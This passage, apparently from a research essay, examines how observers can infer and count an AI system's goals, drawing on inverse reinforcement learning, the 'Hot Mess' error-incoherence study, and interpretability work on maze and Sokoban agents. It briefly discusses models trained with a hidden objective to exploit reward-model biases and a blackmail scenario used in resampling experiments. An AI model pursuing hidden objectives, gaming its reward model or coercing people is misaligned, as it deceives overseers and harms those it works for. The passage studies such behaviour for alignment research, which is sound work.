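R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discount, and Φ is 5 on a bridge along route A and 0 everywhere else. The courier gains 5 when it steps onto the bridge and loses 5 when it steps off, so these rewards cancel unless a run ends on the bridge. An observer who could read the courier's reward function would find a large bonus for reaching the bridge, but the bonus wouldn't affect the courier's choice of route.

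The problem gets worse if the system may also plan badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns a reward into actions. For a courier that always reaches the depot, three different descriptions predict the same trips. It might want to get there and plan well, it might want to stay away but always choose the worst move for doing so, or it might have no preferences and follow a fixed list of moves.

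Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description of the courier's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. A description of what the courier does needs only a small addition to say that it wants to do exactly that. The true explanation may be more complicated, because it has to say separately what the courier wants and what kinds of mistakes it makes. An observer therefore needs some assumption about planning that the behaviour doesn't supply.

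The scores above all depend on such assumptions. The agents in the balloon grid make random errors at a constant rate, and MEG assumes that utility affects the odds in a particular way. The uncorrected version of MEG gives the good planner and the perverse one the same score. Everitt and colleagues avoid choosing among rewards by assigning the goal themselves, so their measure can't be used to find a goal that nobody assigned.

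### What experiments can recover

An observer who can change the environment can learn much more. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They showed that an observer who can choose how actions lead from one state to another needs a small number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. Only its zero point and scale remain unknown, and these don't affect any choice.

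An experimenter can use gambles to measure how much the courier values each outcome. Suppose the courier likes the parcel most and an empty yard least, and let their values be 1 and 0. To measure the lamp's value, the experimenter builds one path that always leads to the lamp and another that leads to the parcel with probability *p* and to the yard otherwise. If the courier chooses the lamp at *p* = 0.5 but the gamble at *p* = 0.75, the lamp is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further choice can halve the range, so seven well-chosen gambles narrow the value to within 0.01. The experimenter can also detect the useless bonus on the bridge by building a path that ends there.

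This requires the strong assumptions that the courier always chooses the best option, understands each new environment, and keeps the same reward throughout. A courier that goes to the parcel 70% of the time violates the first assumption unless its preferences differ between runs. If its choices do include errors, a single choice in a gamble is weak evidence of what it prefers, so the experimenter would need to repeat each gamble and assume something about those errors. The reward may also change, since a new environment can create a goal, as the bowl of cream did for Scheffler's cat.

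Often an observer can't choose the environments and wants to predict what a system will do in one it has never faced. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much past behaviour can reveal about this. They assume that the AI system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment and always chooses what it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer knows the system's goal and is unsure only what the system believes would happen in the new environment.

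The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the old environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, which we can call level 1. Among them, everyone given the first treatment does well, compared with half of those given the second. The AI must now treat patients who all take another drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1, so the first treatment seems clearly better for them.

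But the other 60% of patients didn't have level 1 naturally, and nobody has seen how they would respond if a drug put them there. The AI might believe that they would all do badly on the first treatment and well on the second:

- The first treatment would then succeed in 40% of cases.
- The second would succeed in 20% + 60% = 80%.

The AI could therefore believe that the first treatment is worse by as much as 0.4. At the other extreme, it might believe that the first treatment would succeed in every case and the second in only 20%, making the first better by 0.8. All of this is consistent with its past behaviour, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In general, with nothing else known about the patient, the lowest possible advantage of treatment *d* over treatment *d′* is:

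P_d(level 1, success) − [P_d′(level 1, success) + 1 − P_d′(level 1)]

If this is above 0, the AI won't choose *d′*. Suppose that 90% of patients had started at level 1, with the same success rates. The first treatment would then succeed in at least 90% of cases and the second in at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose the second. With these success rates, the first treatment is certain to do better if more than two-thirds of patients naturally have level 1.

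These bounds are the tightest that can be drawn from the observed behaviour without further assumptions. For any choice the formula fails to rule out, Bellot and colleagues can construct a set of beliefs that fits everything the AI has done and makes that choice the best one. Observing the AI in several environments can tighten the bounds. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

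The bounds also loosen if the AI has learned to pursue a proxy. In the medical example, if it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured result in at least 90% of the cases where that result is good, it could believe that the first treatment is worse by as much as 0.64, instead of 0.4. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured result, the limit is 1, the largest difference possible. A new condition that was very rare in the old environment has almost the same effect, even if the observer knows the goal exactly. If the parcel and the lamp had almost never been in different places before the experimenter built the fork, we could learn almost nothing from the courier's earlier trips about which way it would go.

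## Counting goals when runs differ

The invented courier's 70 to 30 split between the parcel and the lamp may come from a single preference for the parcel, which the courier follows unreliably. Or the courier may want the parcel on some runs and the lamp on others, and always go to the one it wants. Both would produce the same split, so an observer who sees only one choice per run can't tell them apart, however many runs there are.

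### Two forks in a row

Suppose the experimenter takes away whatever the courier has reached and brings the courier to a second fork, with a new parcel on one arm and a new lamp on the other. The experimenter randomly chooses which arm gets the parcel and which gets the lamp each time.

If the courier has the same odds at every fork and its choices are independent, it will choose the parcel twice in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs, the lamp twice in 9%, and one of each in 42%. If it keeps one goal for the whole run and always acts on it, it will choose the parcel twice in 70% of runs, the lamp twice in 30%, and never one of each.

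A courier could also lean towards the parcel more on some runs than on others and still make errors. Suppose it chooses the parcel with probability *a* in a fraction *w* of its runs and with probability *b* in the rest, and let *p* be its overall rate of choosing the parcel. The share of runs with one of each is then:

one of each = 2p(1 − p) − 2w(1 − w)(a − b)²

If the noise is independent, only the first term remains. The second term grows as the two kinds of run differ more. In the table, every courier chooses the parcel 70% of the time overall. The last column shows roughly how many two-fork runs an observer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from independent noise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. These figures assume that the observer knows the overall rate and looks only at how often the courier chooses one of each.

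| Chance of choosing the parcel (invented) | Parcel twice | One of each | Lamp twice | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every run | 49% | 42% | 9% | – |
| 80% on half the runs, 60% on the rest | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3,750 |
| 90% on half the runs, 50% on the rest | 53% | 34% | 13% | 230 |
| 90% on two-thirds of runs, 30% on the rest | 57% | 26% | 17% | 55 |
| 100% on 70% of runs, 0% on the rest | 70% | 0% | 30% | 6 |

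Adding forks to each run is more efficient than adding runs. With ten forks per run, the variance in the number of parcels from run to run would be 2.1 for the courier with constant odds and 3.0 for the one that alternates between 80% and 60%. The observer could detect that difference in about 90 runs, compared with 3,750 runs of two forks each.

If the choices within a run are correlated, something that lasts through the run must affect them, but it may not be a goal. A dirty camera that makes parcels hard to see for a whole run would have the same effect. To check, the experimenter could take the runs in which the courier first went to the lamp and put the parcel at the second fork where the courier can't miss it.

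### When the first choice binds the second

A courier with no goal at the start can also produce 70, 0 and 30. It might choose at random at the first fork and then repeat that choice. A language-model agent could easily do this, because its first choice stays in the text it reads before making the second.

Economists face the same problem with shoppers who buy the same brand every week. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) explains that the cause may be a lasting preference for the brand, or habit and the cost of switching. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) calls the persistence "spurious" when it comes from hidden, lasting preferences, because it aims to measure the effect of past choices. Someone looking for goals wants to remove that effect instead.

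One way to do this is to save the courier's complete internal state just before the first fork, let it choose, then restore the saved state, which erases that choice, and let it choose again with new random numbers. If the courier already had a goal before the fork, its two choices will match, and many such pairs will again come out at 70, 0 and 30. If the first choice was random and only influenced what came after it, the pairs will come out at 49, 42 and 9. Starting a new run wouldn't work, because the courier might also start with a new goal. With a language model, the experimenter can delete everything after a certain point in the text and sample again, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail scenario.

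Even if the first choice was random, the courier may have acquired a goal by making it. Someone who tosses a coin to pick a restaurant and then walks there through the rain has the goal of reaching that restaurant. A fresh start therefore helps show when a goal arose. To find out whether the courier has a goal after its first choice, the experimenter still has to block its route or make the object worthless.

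Three forks allow another check, which doesn't need a saved state. If each run has a fixed leaning and its choices are otherwise independent, runs with two parcels and one lamp should have the lamp first, second or third equally often. A courier with no fixed leaning might instead tend to repeat itself, choosing the parcel again after 85% of parcel choices and the lamp again after 65% of lamp choices. The lamp would then come second in 3.7% of all runs and first or last in 8.9% each. An imbalance like this is evidence against a fixed leaning, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about a similar test, which can't distinguish the influence of past choices from persistent noise or changing preferences.

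### Fitting several goals to a record

Most records of behaviour are messier than a series of forks, and the observer may not know what the candidate goals are. *Multiple-intention inverse reinforcement learning* handles this by fitting several reward functions, called intentions, to one set of records. Some versions assign one intention to each run, while others let the intention change partway through.

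Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, present a method of the second kind, called PRISM. It alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each intention *k* produced each move *a*:

r_k = f_k × π_k(a | s) / Σⱼ f_j × π_j(a | s)

Here π_k(a | s) is the probability of the move under intention *k*, and f_k is the weight that a small neural network gives to that intention, based on the run so far. Suppose a mouse turns left, and the network gives equal weight to seeking water and going home. If a left turn has a probability of 0.8 under the first intention and 0.2 under the second, there is an 80% chance that the mouse was seeking water. The second step uses these probabilities to refit the reward functions and retrain the network, then the process repeats.

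Sheng and colleagues first tried PRISM on simulated agents whose goals they knew. Each agent headed for one corner of a grid, and every barrier it met made it more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. PRISM recovered both goals and predicted new runs better than four other methods, though the researchers had set the number of intentions to two.

The researchers then used records of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, where a mouse could get water at most once every 90 seconds. PRISM's predictions of data it hadn't been fitted to kept improving as they added intentions. They settled on three, partly because the improvement levelled off from four onwards and partly because they already knew the task involved two clear events, getting water and returning home. They interpreted the third intention as exploring.

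It is also unclear whether each intention is a separate goal. The exploring intention had no main destination. In records of people remotely operating robot arms, the researchers used PRISM to find four intentions, which they called approach, grasp, carry and idle. Someone moving an object probably has one goal throughout, with approaching and grasping as means to it.

Sheng and colleagues consider their results evidence that both animals and artificial agents switch between discrete goals. PRISM's good predictions give this some support, but the method assumes that each move serves one of a fixed number of rewards, so it would also divide a gradually changing preference into discrete goals. In the mouse experiment, the researchers also penalised rapid switching, which partly explains why the intentions lasted for long stretches.

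*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not require the observer to choose the number of intentions in advance. The algorithm goes through the runs one at a time and assigns each to an existing intention or a new one. The prior probability of assigning a run to an existing intention depends on how many other runs already belong to it. The observer still has to decide how readily the algorithm creates new intentions, and that affects the count.

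None of these methods can distinguish one noisy preference from two fixed goals using the courier's single-fork runs, because both give the 70 to 30 split exactly the same probability. If 100 two-fork runs came out at 70, 0 and 30, two fixed goals would fit better by about 61 nats, easily enough to justify the extra goal.

### Different mixtures with the same frequencies

Economists often describe variable behaviour with *random-utility models*, in which people always choose what they like best but their preferences vary. The observer tries to infer the mixture of preferences from how often people choose each option, but in general different mixtures can produce identical choice frequencies. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits Fishburn with showing this in 1998.

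In an invented example, two couriers rank four objects from best to worst, and each keeps one ranking for a whole run.

| | Half of its runs | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Courier 1 | parcel, lamp, battery, sack | lamp, parcel, sack, battery |
| Courier 2 | parcel, lamp, sack, battery | lamp, parcel, battery, sack |

The two couriers choose any given object at the same rate as each other, whichever objects the experimenter offers. For example, both choose the parcel over the lamp half the time and the battery over the sack half the time. But if the experimenter offers both pairs in the same run, then after taking the parcel, Courier 1 always takes the battery and Courier 2 always takes the sack. This is another reason to use several forks. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) similarly finds that recording joint choices, as well as separate frequencies, can help to identify the mixture.

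The gambles used to measure the lamp's value can sometimes identify the mixture from frequencies alone. Suppose the lamp is worth 0.2 on half the courier's runs and 0.9 on the rest, on a scale from 0 for an empty yard to 1 for the parcel. As the gamble's chance of leading to the parcel rises, the share of runs in which the courier chooses the gamble over the lamp jumps from none to half at 0.2, and from half to all at 0.9. In 2006, Gul and Pesendorfer proved that gambles always identify the mixture if every preference in it follows expected utility. Lin extends this to people who also dislike disappointment. But for another close relative of expected utility, the mixture is identifiable with three prizes but not with four or more.

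These results treat all variation as changes in preference rather than mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues used a formula in which one steady preference leads to noisy choices. The same formula describes an agent that makes no mistakes but whose utilities get a random boost before every choice, if the boosts follow a type I extreme value distribution, as in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*. The 70 to 30 courier could therefore have one preference and make errors, or have a new preference at every fork. The difference matters little, because a preference that lasts for one choice doesn't help predict the next.

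### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

A more recent proposal measures how consistent a system's mistakes are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. Variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ from that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

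To calculate this for the invented courier, write a trip to the parcel as (1, 0) and a trip to the lamp as (0, 1), and let the parcel be the target. Its average choice is (0.7, 0.3). Using squared distances, one of the measures in the paper, gives:

bias² = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18

variance = 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42

The error-incoherence is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. If the target is the lamp, the same behaviour scores 0.30. In a two-way choice scored like this, error-incoherence equals the rate at which the system reaches the target, so a courier that reached the parcel 99% of the time would score 0.99. The score is also the same whether the courier chooses again at every fork or keeps one goal for the whole run, because either way it goes to the parcel 70% of the time.

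Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They took at least 30 samples for each question or repair.

On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though that trend was noisy.

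In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways than by pursuing a stable wrong goal, unless developers trained them on a badly chosen goal.

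*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The spread in answers would then come from the questions and show little about the models.

Low variance isn't good evidence of a coherent goal. In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment couldn't follow the procedure to the end, but nobody would infer that stopping early was their goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the “Hot Mess” paper, agreed in a reply with the point about the broken model.

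High variance isn't good evidence against a goal either. Sohl-Dickstein argues that if a model pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, high variance suggests that the goal will differ between instances and over time. The measurements are better evidence for differences between instances than for changes over time, because they compare separate attempts at the same task. They don't show whether a model sticks to one wrong goal throughout an attempt. For example, the courier that never slips would score 0.70 with the parcel as the target, yet it pursues the lamp at every fork in 30% of its runs.

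In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a commenter replying on behalf of the researchers accepts that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The commenter also says the researchers didn't study whether errors within a single transcript are related. Counting goals requires that within-transcript measurement, which the two forks provide.

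### How finely to describe a goal

Even an observer who knows that the courier wants the parcel on every run may not know whether it wants any parcel or only this one. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly ask whether their mouse would chase a replacement if someone took the cheese away, and whether it would still go to the cheese if it could only eat it later. More generally, they describe a goal as a list of propositions about the world, and ask how anyone can distinguish a system directed towards the state the list describes from one directed towards that state with one more proposition added. They think this is very hard without exact definitions of the goals, which they consider impractical outside toy examples.

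An experimenter can test any one extra proposition by changing whether it is true. But there are endlessly many propositions to add, so the experimenter needs a rule for when adding one makes a different goal.

One rule is to add a detail only if it improves predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. Suppose the invented courier meets a red parcel and a lamp at 100 forks and chooses the parcel at 80 of them. At another 100 forks the parcel is blue, and the courier chooses it at 60. A single preference for parcels predicts 70% in both cases. Separate preferences for red and blue parcels fit the choices better by about 4.8 nats. A common penalty for one extra adjustable number is half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 2.6 here, so the observer should distinguish the colours. With the same percentages and only 20 forks in total, the gain would be about 0.5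 and the penalty 1.5, so one preference would be enough.

By this rule, the number of goals tends to grow with the amount of data, because even a tiny difference will eventually outweigh the penalty. The observer can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference matters. But even a difference that large may have nothing to do with goals. The courier might choose red parcels more often only because it can see them from further away.

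A second rule counts two descriptions as one goal if interventions that affect one also affect the other. If a mouse that has eaten its fill of cheddar also loses interest in cream cheese, the two probably serve one goal. If it loses interest only in cheddar, it may want each for its own sake. To test whether the mouse's goal is "cheese now" or just "cheese", the experimenter can lock the cheese away for an hour and see whether the mouse comes back.

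The wrong intervention can make two goals look like one. A flat battery, for example, would stop the courier from going to either the parcel or the lamp even if they were separate goals. The wrong intervention can also make one goal look like two. If cheddar makes a mouse ill and it then avoids cheddar but still eats cream cheese, its one goal all along may have been to get safe food, and it has only learned that cheddar is a bad way to achieve it. Feeding the mouse is a better test because it changes what the mouse needs without teaching it that either cheese is dangerous.

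A third rule is to consider new cases. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would go for cheese in another grid. A mouse that wanted cheese would start looking for it there, whereas one that had learned a separate habit for each grid would have no habit to follow. So the right description of the mouse's goal covers all and only the new cases in which it still pursues the outcome.

### One goal or many habits

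This last rule is useful when a system has learned many similar behaviours. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective, which led it to exploit many biases in a reward model. A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and its biases are the features it scores too highly. The experiment below borrows that idea, but its details and numbers are invented.

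Suppose developers have a language model read about 50 biases in a reward model. For example, the reward model gives higher scores to poems that mention the sea and to travel advice that ends with a proverb. The developers then reward the language model for exploiting 40 of these biases and leave out the other 10. After training, it exploits those 40 biases in 80% of relevant answers. It may have learned 40 separate habits, or it may have the single goal of getting high scores.

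The 10 biases that the developers left out can help distinguish these explanations. A model with the single goal should exploit them about as often as the rest, provided it remembers what it read. A model with 40 habits should exploit them no more than a comparison model that read the same descriptions but was never rewarded. If the comparison model exploited them in 5% of relevant answers and the trained model in 60%, 40 completely separate habits couldn't explain the difference.

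Broader habits might, though. A model that has learned to put the sea into poems may also put the moon into them, because the requests are similar. The developers should therefore choose 10 biases that don't resemble the other 40 and check the result for each, because an average of 60% could mean that the model exploits all 10 fairly often, or that it always exploits the six most familiar ones and never exploits the other four.

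They can also change what the model believes about the scores, for example by telling it that the reward model now penalises poems that mention the sea and favours poems that mention bread. If high scores are the model's goal, it should take out the sea and put in bread, although nobody has ever rewarded it for mentioning bread. If it keeps writing about the sea, that behaviour has probably become a habit, even if the goal of high scores first led to it. The model could also change its poems at once but still end its travel advice with a proverb after hearing that proverbs now lower the score. The developers would then have found one goal that explains most of the 40 behaviours, and at least one habit that no longer depends on it.

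## Looking for the goal inside the network

A language model that exploits 40 biases because its goal is to get high scores may have a single internal state that drives all 40 behaviours, while one with 40 separate habits may not. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for that state directly.

It isn't obvious what they would have to find. Suppose a version of the invented courier keeps its destination somewhere in its own network instead of reading it from a map. A researcher who claims to have found that destination could mean any of four things, each more demanding than the last:

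1. *Decoding.* The researcher can read the destination from the network's activity.
2. *Influence.* Changing that activity changes what the courier does.
3. *Redirection.* Changing it in a chosen way sends the courier to a new end, such as the empty yard, with its skills intact.
4. *Common control.* The same state governs every route to the end, so the change works whether the courier takes A or has to use B.

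Suppose the researcher overwrites the state so that it stands for the yard, with results that are also invented. With both routes open, the courier goes to the yard in 80 of 100 runs. With A blocked, it goes to the yard in only 10 of 100 runs and still reaches the depot along B in 75. The state then meets the third standard on the usual route but fails the fourth, because something else controls the detour. The courier had one goal all along, the depot, by a behavioural criterion, but it may have two by a mechanistic criterion.

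### Reading a state and changing it

A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. To train the probe, researchers record activations on many runs, label them with the right answers and adjust the weights until the probe gets most of them right. They then test it on new runs. A nonlinear probe has extra layers, so it can find information that is encoded in more complex ways, but it can also compute more of the answer itself.

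A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. If the courier's camera sees both the parcel and the lamp, a probe can probably read the position of each from the early layers, even if none of the courier's goals involve lamps. A powerful probe could also compute the answer from information that the network never combined. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the network's input. If it does just as well there, its success shows little about what the network has computed.

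To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change that state. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. In *steering*, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations, often the weights that a probe learned for some answer. Both methods can change behaviour just by disrupting the network, so a good experiment also includes a change that should have no effect, such as copying from a run in which the state has the same content. If changing the state has no effect, the network may still use it, because other components may compensate.

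Even a clean intervention inside a network may change a belief instead of a goal. In the same way, the prankster who moved the depot symbol on the courier's map sent the courier to an empty yard without changing its goal.

### Cheese in a maze

Di Langosco and colleagues, who studied the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines which way the agent goes, then looks for a representation of the cheese inside the network.

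The researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese just across a wall attracts the agent even when the way round is long.

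Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The distances show that the choice isn't random. But the same pattern would appear if the network had a single preference and used it to weigh the cheese against the corner, valuing nearby cheese more.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Even a perfect swap wouldn't change every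 move, since cheese in two different places may lie in the same direction. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent. Setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, though this worked less well far from the path to the top right-hand corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the agent would walk directly to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

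Another experiment shows that the channels don't work like a dial for how much the agent wants cheese. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

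Removing the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This fits a belief about the cheese's location at least as well as a desire for the cheese. A network trained to avoid cheese would also need to track it, and might have 11 channels just like these. The cheese is a goal for this agent because the later layers turn the cheese's position into moves towards it. So these channels meet the first two standards and partly meet the third, but as a record of where the goal is rather than what it is. The fourth standard is unmet because some mechanisms remain unidentified.

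### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A network that plays well therefore seems to need a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in a network that had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

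The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it does either. Both depend on what the agent does later in the game, so they aren't visible on the board. The probes did far better from the network's activity than from the board itself, even when they were given only the 32 numbers for that square. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

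The paths also improve when the network gets more time. The researchers built 80 levels where an obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at the far end, each with versions of different corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the levels straight away when the corridor had length 2, but to do the same at length 14 it had to stand still for three steps first. A search that works back from the end of the corridor would need more time for longer corridors, while a fixed reaction to the first box wouldn't.

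To see whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also used random weights of similar size.

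| Layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long path | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence of influence, though results varied widely between sets of random weights. The evidence is weaker for the boxes, especially in the first layer. But the experiment couldn't show redirection in the sense of the third standard, because an intervention that changed the agent's path counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level.

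Bush and colleagues also tested the agent with an obstacle, like the wall in James's example of Romeo. After the agent's first step, they added a wall across the route it had planned for a box. In the five examples they show, the decoded plan changed over the next few steps to a longer route to the same target. These examples were hand-picked and used specially built levels, so we can't tell from them how often the network replans. They do show the plan itself changing, which someone who saw only the detour would have to infer.

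When the researchers instead removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. In the other two, the agent kept to the longer route. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Someone testing for a goal only by opening better routes could mistake this behavior for a habit.

### How a blocked plan gives way to another

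Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another network with the same design makes its plans. They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which hold future moves, so they didn't need probes to find the plan. If the "push right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there.

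When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't just due to the larger number of path channels, they erased only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%.

The network builds and repairs a plan in roughly five stages:

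1. *Starting.* The sight of a box or a target activates path channels on the squares beside it.
2. *Extending.* Small sets of weights, which work the same way at every square, spread this activity to the next square. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. *Stopping.* Walls produce negative values, which keep the plan from passing through them.
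4. *Pruning.* The same weights carry the negative values back along the path, weakening it from the dead end towards the last junction.
5. *Choosing.* Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other. Once the failed branch is weak enough, the alternative takes over and grows until the part from the box meets the part from the target.

In one large level, the plan growing backwards from the target came to a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on, met a wall, turned there and soon ran into another wall. Negative values then spread back along this branch, and the turn at the junction, which led to the box, became active. When the researchers changed the negative values at the second wall to positive ones, the network kept the failed branch and its plan went straight through the wall.

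They tried the same change in 512 levels, wherever part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold imminent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative values in the imminent-move channels also serve other purposes, such as determining which of two directions is chosen.

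The walls in the large level were there from the start, so this network was dropping a bad plan, not reacting to a new obstacle. The new walls in Bush and colleagues' examples probably worked in much the same way, by producing a negative value in the middle of an existing plan. This could also explain why the agent sometimes missed a shortcut. Removing a wall doesn't produce a negative value on the old route, so the old plan can keep suppressing the new one.

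Both studies changed the network's plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues also compared doing this with and without probes. They edited the network's activity to make it take a different next move. For the agent's own movements, editing the path channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probes worked 20.7% of the time. For the boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the gap to probes also giving weight to channels that happen to vary with the plan but don't affect the move. Such a probe can predict well and still be a poor guide to what the network uses.

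The mechanism also affects which goals we should attribute to the network. Its training penalised every extra step, and it usually picks short routes. These routes usually win because they connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent a route's length. When the researchers gave the network two half-built plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, it chose the longer one. When the longer plan had three squares missing, it chose the shorter. Saving steps therefore looks like one of the network's goals under a behavioural criterion based on ordinary levels, but more like a side effect of how the search works under a functional criterion.

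A failure can also mislead an observer. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed one kind of zigzag level when the board was larger than 15 by 15. It was still extending plans towards the right targets, but the signal was too weak and faded before reaching them. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve these levels on boards up to 25 by 25.

Of the systems in this section, the Sokoban network comes closest to meeting the fourth standard. The same channels hold the original route and its replacement, and both routes are tied to the same target. This doesn't show how many goals the network has. Each box has its own path to its own target, so the network could have the single goal of solving the level or four goals that it pursues in turn. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which a single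 goal covering all four would have to influence.

### A language model on a grid

The networks above each learned one game. Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI that can take its task from written instructions. Their prompt drew a grid in text, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall, and told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, with ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and openness. The model saw the whole grid before every move. The researchers had tried hiding parts of it, but the model kept retracing its steps, as did the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was poor ability or the lack of a goal.

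When everything was visible, the share of optimal moves fell as grids became larger and more crowded. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, which counts against explanations such as a habit of moving right.

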